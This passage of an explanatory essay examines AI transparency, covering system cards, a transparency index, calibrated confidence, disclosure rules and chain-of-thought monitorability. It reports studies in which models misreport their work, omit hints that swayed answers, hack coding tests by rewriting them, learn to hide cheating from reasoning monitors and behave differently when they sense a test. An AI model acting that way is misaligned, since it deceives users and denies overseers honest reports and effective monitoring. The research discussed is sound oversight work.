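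Even a good figure would describe the model, not the product she uses. Anthropic ran many of the tests on Mythos. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, because of safety instructions in the system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, usually out of users' sight. If she uses the same model through another company's health app, it will have different instructions, and the published results may not hold there.

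Anthropic describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. The contents of that mix affect how much the test scores mean, because they may include the test questions or close copies of them.

System cards do report problems with the models they describe. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main findings in a commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One is that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. It would therefore be useful for anyone who gives such a model a long task to ask it what went wrong. But most people will only hear of this finding if somebody like Mowshowitz reads the card for them. Mowshowitz also remarks that many things have to be in a card "in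 case something goes wrong", which would explain some of the length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, comes closer to what a patient would look for, with sections on health, on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and on how the models did in cases that users had flagged.

All these results apply to ordinary use only if a model behaves the same way there as it does in tests. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks with the release described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic examined the new model's internal activity during behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema credits Anthropic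 with measuring this but objects that the card contains little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the published results are too flattering, or by how much.

### Scoring the companies

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a group of university researchers (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much developers disclose overall. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people use to build many different products.) They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient answer, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies.

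The questions are grouped by stage of the supply chain. Thirty-four cover how the model was made, such as where the data came from, how the company treated the workers who produced some of it, and how much water the final training run used. Thirty cover the model and its release, such as its size and whether outsiders could reproduce the tests. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, including whether the company has published the default system prompt for at least one of its products.

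The average score was 40.69, and the companies fell into three clusters.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that IBM had the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about the model. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download did not guarantee a good score, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all did so and averaged only 30.

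The three top-ranked companies sell mainly to other businesses. A large corporate customer, unlike a patient with a free account, can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers about training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers ranked in the middle because they want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one.

The drop from the 2024 average of 58 does not by itself show that transparency collapsed within about a year and a half.

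The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored a different set of companies, including four new ones (DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and the two that scored 14). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so roughly half of the fall comes from the change in which companies were scored.

The way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, which could include information it had never published before. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit one, down from 74%. The researchers compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own reports the year before. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, and some of that drop may be because it didn't submit a report.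 Even so, if a team of researchers with an AI search agent couldn't find the information, users can't either.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. But the low scores are better established than the downward trend, because the latest edition, from December 2025, is the only one that uses the new questions.

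The Index also measures disclosure, which is narrower than usefulness to users. A company gets its point for disclosing a test result whether the result is good or bad, so the patient can't learn from IBM's score of 95 how well IBM's models answer medical questions.

### Warnings and statements of confidence

Few people will read a system card before asking a chatbot about a headache, so what appears on the screen probably matters more. Chatbots usually display a notice that they can make mistakes. This is true, but it doesn't help users much in deciding which answers to doubt, because the same notice appears under right and wrong answers.

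A system could tell her by attaching a confidence to each answer. For this to work, the system has to be calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct, and likewise for every other level:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Suppose two chatbots each answer 200 medical questions, half of them with a stated confidence of 90% and half with 60%.

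| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers, chatbot A | Correct answers, chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 55 |

Chatbot A is calibrated. Chatbot B is overconfident, by 15 percentage points in the first row and 5 in the second. Its expected calibration error, the average of these gaps weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 10 points.

Useful confidence has to be calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If chatbot A gave the same answers but attached a confidence of 75% to all of them, it would still be perfectly calibrated, since 150 of the 200 are correct. But as with a standing notice, the patient couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be right.

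A developer can use the same numbers to decide when a model should decline to answer. If chatbot A answers only when it is 90% confident, it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If it answers everything, it gives 150 right and 50 wrong. Anthropic reported a shift of this kind for Mythos 5.1. Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the user. Someone doing a quiz loses little from a wrong guess, but a pregnant woman with high blood pressure could lose a great deal and would probably prefer the model that declines to answer more often.

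Training a model to be a pleasant assistant can damage its calibration. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The expected calibration error was below 1 percentage point before this training and about 7 points after it. That model is old now, and users don't see these internal probabilities. They see the model's wording, which can be as confident for a guess as for a fact.

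Experiments suggest that people respond to a system's stated confidence. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Those who saw the model's confidence followed it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should have. But their predictions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they had little to add when the model was unsure. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if you have a better option than accepting it, such as the patient's option of calling a midwife.

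The results for medical questions are more encouraging. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people such questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

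*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments are few, but their results are better than those for explanations, which mostly made people follow a system more whether or not it was right. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the phrases that made people more accurate also lowered their confidence in the system, so a deployer who judges a product by how much customers trust it may be tempted to remove the phrases.

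### What an assistant may disclose about itself

Users can also question the chatbot directly. Suppose an online pharmacy's system prompt instructs its chatbot to recommend the pharmacy's own brand of painkiller, and the patient asks the chatbot whether it has instructions to favour any product.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows a model to keep a deployer's instructions confidential, but by default the model should not mislead users. In one example, a user asks for the exact instructions, and the model replies that it can't share them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude decline to share a system prompt or to name the model behind a product. But Claude must not actively deny being Claude, and it must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

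The patient is much better off if the chatbot declines to discuss its instructions than if it denies having any. After a refusal, she knows that there may be instructions and can look for a second opinion, whereas a denial leaves her with a false belief and no reason to look further. The pharmacy loses very little by giving up the denial, because its competitors still can't read the prompt. But the rule gives the patient only limited help, since she learns that the pharmacy is keeping something back but not whether it is relevant to her headache.

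A published rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied with system-prompt requests to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm, and users are least likely to catch a deployer's small lies.

A system can also mislead users without stating anything false, by giving them worse answers without telling them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how well the model would help with building advanced language models. A reader in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted Anthropic's explanation that this limit, unlike those on biology and cybersecurity, would "not be visible to the user". A user affected by it would have received a weakened answer and assumed it was the model's best.

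Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June, and the card's list of changes for 11 June includes an update to this limit. According to *claude fable 5*, an online copy of the card, such requests now go to one of Anthropic's Opus models, and the limit is now of the same kind as the others. Anthropic also tells users on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity go to less capable models. This kind of disclosure takes one sentence and lets people with a legitimate question take it elsewhere.

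### Admitting to being a machine

The most basic disclosure is telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. Some laws now require this. It can have drawbacks, though it seems easy to do.

For *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 698 people online to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Over many rounds, players therefore do well if they can establish and maintain cooperation.

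About half of the participants played at least 50 rounds with another person. The others played with a bot, which used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives an occasional lapse and punishes persistent defection. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite. This let them separate the effect of playing with a bot from the effect of believing that the partner was one.

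People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans, because the bots kept cooperation steady over the game while cooperation between humans declined. But people who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated less, by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This gap was not significant in the first round but was by the second, whatever the partner had done in the first, and it persisted through 50 rounds. The researchers also told another 190 players that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human, but the advice had no apparent effect on their behavior.

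The suspicion may have been partly self-fulfilling. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, and as that estimate falls, it becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Bots that disclosed they were bots faced more defection, so their estimates fell further.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues stress that they tested only one kind of disclosure and one kind of performance. They suggest, for example, that people might find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot because they don't have to worry about embarrassing it. The experiment also took place before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since.

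Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think that if the result does hold more widely, the people who deal with bots would have to decide whether to let them pass as human. But a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of being deceived. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, where the jury accepts not seeing the musicians in order to choose better.

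The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a jury knows that there is a screen and nobody tells it anything false. Letting bots pass as human could also hurt people. Participants in the experiment cooperated less with humans they mistook for bots, and if any voice on the phone might be a machine, callers could start to cooperate less with everyone.

### When people trust less after disclosure

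People who admit to using AI also lose trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when participants were told that a human had reviewed the work. It fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

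Such a loss of trust is a drawback of transparency only if the earlier trust was deserved. If students assumed that their professor had read every essay closely, and the professor had not, the disclosure corrected a mistake. If the AI grades as fairly as the professor would have, the students are now too suspicious. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring only trust before and after the disclosure. They also have to measure how good the grading is.

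The prisoner's dilemma experiment comes closer to doing this because it has payoffs. Participants who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), and the bots sustained cooperation at least as well as humans did. The loss of trust therefore seems to have harmed participants, and to have come from a prejudice about bots that experience did not correct. In the experiments on medical questions, by contrast, people who trusted the system less got more answers right.

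In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) studied how readers feel and what they do after a disclosure of AI use. They had 40 people read short news articles, all of which ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some articles carried no notice, some had a single line about the use of AI, and some had a paragraph describing which steps involved AI, mentioning human review and giving an address for reporting errors. Readers could spend a token to see the source behind an article.

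A one-line notice about how the articles were made did not lower readers' trust, but a paragraph-long notice did, and it also made them less willing to subscribe. Both notices led readers to check sources more often, especially the longer one. The study is small, and everyone read the articles without notices first, so some of the change may come from the order. Still, without a notice, readers were trusting articles without knowing how they had been made, and checking more is a reasonable response to finding out. About two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed notice, even though it lowered trust.

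## Does a model's written reasoning show why it gave its answer?

System cards and on-screen warnings describe a chatbot in general, so a pregnant patient can't use them to find out how it handled her question. The chain of thought might help, because the model writes it while working on that question. But experiments show that this text often leaves out something that changed the answer.

### How a model reasons in writing

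A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Everything it has written so far is an input to its choice of the next word, so this working can be part of the computation. Suppose a pregnant patient with a headache mentions on 30 November that her last period began on 20 April. The model can work out that she is 32 weeks pregnant, write this down, and use it when it considers what a headache might mean at that stage.

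Writing also lets the model solve harder problems. The model runs through a limited number of layers for each word, which restricts how many steps it can carry out in sequence without writing anything. Korbak (2025) argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that today's models therefore need to write out some of their reasoning for difficult tasks, but not for easy ones.

Developers train this ability with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, an automatic check scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make reasoning that led to good answers more likely. This favours text that helps the model reach a good answer, whether or not it fully explains the answer to a reader. The model can also use information that it doesn't write in its reasoning, because the patient's whole message stays in the input. If she adds that she thinks it's only stress,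 her remark could push the model towards a milder answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test catches them all:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. To detect this, researchers plant something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
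- The model may need to write in order to compute the answer, although the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can delete or alter parts of the text and see whether the answer changes.
- The model may hide information in its choice and order of words, a technique known as steganography. Researchers can reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model does worse.

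*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of their reasoning at a time. The models judged whether texts were positive or negative and solved maths problems. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Some models trained to reason with reinforcement learning depended more on their written reasoning. A low percentage doesn't prove that the reasoning was only for show, since a model may state the same point twice, or the task may be easy enough to answer without any reasoning.

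### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness uses planted hints:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D.
2. They ask again, with a hint in the question that points to another option, say C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of them, the score is 25%. Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice, so researchers have to allow for changes that the hint didn't cause.

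Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a well-known version of the experiment. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer. In others, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, given the answer, and left to decide whether to use it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. With the more worrying hints, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

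The unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the same study, reports that faithfulness was 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1 on the harder of two question sets.

Anthropic also tried to improve faithfulness by training a version of Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, where it would have to rely more on its reasoning. Faithfulness scores at first rose by 63% from their starting level on one question set and 41% on the other, but levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

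In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a model has to choose which of four things increases cancer risk. After seeing a hint for "fish", it writes a long argument that fish is the right answer and never mentions the hint, so a reader would not learn that it chose fish for the reward.

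These results show that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. People rarely plant answers in their questions, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks were too easy to require written reasoning. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* similarly objects that a model can notice and follow a simple hint without writing anything, so the experiment reveals little about tasks too complicated to do without written reasoning.

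The problem has persisted since the 2025 study, whose models are now old. The 11 models in the 2026 comparison described earlier also didn't mention most influences by default. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's recent system cards still describe unfaithful reasoning, though the company's more powerful models do better in its internal tests. For some models, outsiders can only run the test on a summary of the reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the full reasoning did.

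### Faithful enough to catch a problem

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still tell a reader what they need to know. Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that for most practical purposes researchers don't need to establish that the reasoning is faithful, only that it is monitorable. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. Faithful reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French. Conversely, a model might leave out most of its computation but write that it is going to trick the tests, and a monitor could catch it from that sentence alone.

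OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. A second model, the monitor, is used to infer something about the first model's behaviour. Some evaluations are versions of the hint test, in which researchers change the input and check whether the monitor can detect the influence of the change. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a small number of theorems, and the monitor has to identify which route the model took. A third group uses outcomes that researchers can verify. For example, a model that passes the tests for an impossible coding task must have cheated, and the monitor looks for evidence of this.

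Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose the monitor reads 100 transcripts in which a model cheated and 100 in which it didn't. If it flags 80 of the cheating transcripts and clears 95 of the others, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing would score 0.25, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because models misbehave at different rates. When a model cheats in 1% of tasks, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time but scores 0.

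OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Further reinforcement learning didn't make models materially harder to monitor in the two training runs OpenAI examined, but OpenAI warned that much larger runs might.

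Monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A patient who has offered the chatbot her own theory should worry about this tendency in particular. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint. This helped monitors, but mostly when they could read the new chain of thought as well as the reply. The replies themselves revealed little, so the patient may learn less by questioning the chatbot than someone who can read its reasoning.

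A worried person skimming the same text would also be a worse monitor than the one in these experiments, because she has no instructions about what to look for. The experiments usually used GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length and check for something the researchers had specified in advance.

### GPT-6 Astra writes out less

OpenAI's findings from December 2025 were fairly reassuring, but its results for GPT-6 Astra nine months later were not. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop in monitorability to shorter reasoning, including chains of thought that were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on longer chains of thought of the same length, much of the difference disappeared.

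The gap remained in a test with health questions, where the researchers checked whether a patient's opinion had influenced the answer. The opinion shifted the answers of Astra, the newer model, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Earlier models had the same problem in tests with hints. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. A patient might therefore learn more about this influence from Astra's answers, even though a monitor would learn less from its reasoning.

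Astra also depends less on written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when researchers prevented it from reasoning in text. The UK government's testers suggested that the tasks it could manage this way might be about ten times longer than before, measured by how long people take to do them. If a model can do something harmful without first reasoning in text, a monitor can check only its actions.

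Astra can also control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI gave the models problems along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, while Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. When OpenAI told it not to reason about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and then answered correctly.

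This shows that a model's written reasoning can be completely unrelated to its answer, at least on a question that needs little reasoning. It doesn't show that Astra normally hides anything. OpenAI based its findings about evasion largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require written reasoning should still leave evidence of that reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra followed security and safety restrictions more reliably than Sol, and gave this as its reason for releasing Astra.

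Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says it didn't intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often. Mills also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told journalists that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives several reasons. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Pachocki hopes that researchers can reverse some of these trends, or combine chains of thought with readings of a model's activations.

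Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman found that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible and informative. For text of the same length, Gemini 4 Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning. Anthropic reported a slight increase in this ability for Claude Mythos 5.1. Each developer uses its own tests, so nobody can rank the companies from these statements, but all three report at least some change for the worse.

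### What readers notice

Even a complete chain of thought helps users only if they can follow it and spot its mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people. Each participant saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, followed by its verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. The researchers had altered the rest by removing an important step (omission), introducing an inconsistency (contradiction), or adding an invented detail (hallucination).

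| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were reasonably good at noticing contradictions and invented details, and they trusted the system less when the reasoning contained them. They missed most omissions, which is worrying because omissions were also the most common error in the unaltered reasoning the researchers examined from six models. The patient could spot a wrong assumption about her dates, but she might well not notice if the chatbot never considered her blood pressure. An unmentioned hint is even harder to spot, because the argument may look complete without it.

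Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about two-fifths but hardly changed their agreement or trust. A survey that asked only about trust in the system would have missed this effect.

Trust was strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and people who trusted the system more were less likely to report an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues suggest that people who like a verdict examine the reasoning less. But people could also have rejected the verdict because they noticed an error. The experiment asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error, so people reading a chatbot's reasoning for their own purposes may notice even fewer errors.

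The length of written reasoning is another obstacle. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens per maths question. The paper's system uses another language model to divide the reasoning into labelled phases and summarise each one. Users can view the phases as nested blocks or along a timeline, and open any phase to read the original text. In a study with 18 people, both displays helped participants understand the model's reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort than the raw text did.

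This helps someone who wants to find the step where the model used her dates. But Felder and colleagues make no claim about whether the reasoning matches what happened inside the model, and an unfaithful account could be more convincing if readers understand it better. The raw text may also become harder to read. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents with plain-language interpretations printed next to the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

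Park and colleagues showed reasoning to everyone, so their experiment doesn't show whether seeing it raises trust. Other studies give some reason for concern. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people's subjective ratings rose but their performance did not. It also cites research in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that people became more confident but no more accurate on visual puzzles, though they did not find this on logic questions.

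Conklin and North are preparing a more direct test. It will compare ordinary chat, chat with the raw reasoning, and a workspace in which users can trace and revise the reasoning. All three will use the same conversations, with both correct and incorrect advice. They plan to count how often people accept bad advice and reject good advice, and to measure separately how well people understand the reasoning.

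## Should users see a model's reasoning, or is it safer to hide it?

The experiment that Conklin and North are preparing requires a model whose raw reasoning people can read, but the leading commercial developers have mostly stopped providing it. They give two safety reasons. Reasoning written for an audience may stop being informative to the people who monitor models, and competitors can use visible reasoning to copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. But these companies also profit from being hard to copy, and their customers pay for reasoning they can't see.

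### From full text to summaries

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Customers whose software called the models through OpenAI's API paid for every token of reasoning but never received the text. ChatGPT users saw a summary. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI thought it might later want to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model was manipulating the user. This would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI couldn't train the chain of thought to follow its policies or suit users' preferences. It also didn't want to show users text that it hadn't trained in this way. OpenAI listed user experience and competitive advantage among the other factors in its decision to hide the reasoning.

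Other developers showed more of their models' reasoning at first. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and anyone who runs R1 on their own computers can read everything it writes. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a report by the security company Snyk, notes that the reasoning of proprietary models used to be visible too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now return it as an encrypted block that users can't read, typically with a short summary alongside the answer, although some Anthropic settings still returned the full text in May 2026.

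Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't hide the reasoning from people who run the models themselves. But someone who uses such a model through an app sees only what the app's deployer shows them, so an open-weight model may not help the pregnant patient.

### The argument from oversight

OpenAI's 2024 explanation contains an argument that would apply even if the reasoning held nothing dangerous and no competitor wanted it:

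1. Overseers can learn from a model's reasoning only if the developer doesn't train that reasoning to please its readers.
2. If users see the reasoning, the developer will end up training it to please them.
3. So the developer should not show users the reasoning.

The conclusion also assumes that the overseers' loss would matter more than the users' gain. That seems reasonable for a model that could do serious damage if nobody noticed it misbehaving, and less so for one that only recommends films.

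The best-known test of the first premise is OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). The researchers trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that required completing a program so that it passed a set of tests. Sometimes the model cheated, for example by making the program skip all the tests. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored it and was much better at catching the cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions. The reasoning model often stated its plan openly there, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

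The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model could avoid this penalty by cheating less or by writing less about cheating, and it learned to do both. It cheated less often and completed more tasks honestly than a model trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one example, the chain of thought discussed several possible causes of a bug and gave no sign that the model intended to cheat. The model then rewrote the test so that it would pass regardless of what the program did.

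In this part of the experiment, the monitor could read only the reasoning, not the code changes. Anyone who saw the rewritten test would have had good reason to be suspicious. The reasoning lost most of its value as a warning, but the experiment doesn't show that the cheating became impossible to detect.

Google later got a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed ones would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google cites this as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.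 The episode also shows that hiding the reasoning from users doesn't protect it, since users' reactions played no part in this mistake.

In both cases the penalty targeted what an overseer would be looking for. Training a model to reason politely, or in shorter sentences, might do much less harm, and clearer text could be easier to monitor. Neither company's result settles this. OpenAI found that light pressure on the reasoning can produce more capable and better-behaved models, but it warned that developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions. The first premise is therefore well supported for penalties on admissions of bad behaviour, but uncertain for gentler kinds of training. Pressure from users would probably encourage some of both, since most customers would dislike reading that a model plans to fake its results.

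### What happens when people are watched

The economist Andrea Prat studied a similar problem in people. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) models an expert who has private information and wants to appear competent. Suppose good fund managers buy technology shares more often than bad ones do. If clients can see every trade, a manager whose own research points to selling may buy anyway to look competent. If clients see only the returns, the manager has more reason to act on the research. In Prat's model, an employer gains from seeing results but can lose from also seeing actions, because the expert may do what a competent person would be expected to do.

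A model's reasoning is a bit like the manager's trades, and its answer like the returns. If a developer rewards only good answers, the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look respectable. Prat's employer can't credibly promise to ignore the expert's actions when deciding whom to keep, but a developer can read all of a model's reasoning and still leave it out of the reward calculation.

This separation may not be enough if a model changes its behaviour when it recognises that someone is watching, as Mythos 5.2 sometimes seemed to do in Anthropic's tests. Such a model might conform when watched, even without further training. Still, the comparison with Prat gives developers a stronger reason to keep the reasoning out of the reward than to hide it from users.

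### Would showing the reasoning lead to training it?

The second premise is a plausible prediction about how companies behave. Suppose the patient with the headache reads in the model's chain of thought that she is probably exaggerating. If she complains or posts a screenshot, the company's simplest remedy is to train the model not to write such things.

Developers could also apply this pressure unintentionally. If users read both the reasoning and the answer before rating a response, their ratings will partly reflect how much they liked the reasoning. Training on those ratings will reward reasoning that people like.

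DeepSeek, which shows users its models' full reasoning, has already shaped reasoning with readers in mind. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) describes how the company had R1 write around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained smaller models on the rest. Filtering for readability is far milder than penalizing bad thoughts, and it may have made the smaller models easier to monitor.

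Showing users a summary removes most of this pressure. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that unrestricted reasoning might be unfit for users because it could violate the company's own policies, and suggested that a separate model could summarise or clean up the text. The developer could train that second model to be polite and leave the original model alone. The large developers now do roughly this, so the argument from oversight can't justify showing users nothing.

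Another possibility is to show the original reasoning with a label saying that the developer hasn't trained it to be accurate, polite or safe. The developer would have to ignore complaints about the text and keep any ratings of it out of training. That's technically simple, but a company might stop doing it after a few embarrassing news stories. A label also wouldn't help when the reasoning contains dangerous details that the model left out of its answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* mentions such withheld information as one reason for protecting reasoning. But this could justify hiding the reasoning only for questions on dangerous subjects, such as explosives.

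So the argument mainly supports keeping the reasoning out of training. It supports hiding the reasoning only if developers can't resist training it once users can see it. Hiding it also makes oversight harder, because outsiders who see only a polished summary can't tell if a developer has begun to polish the original reasoning.

### Copying a model through its reasoning

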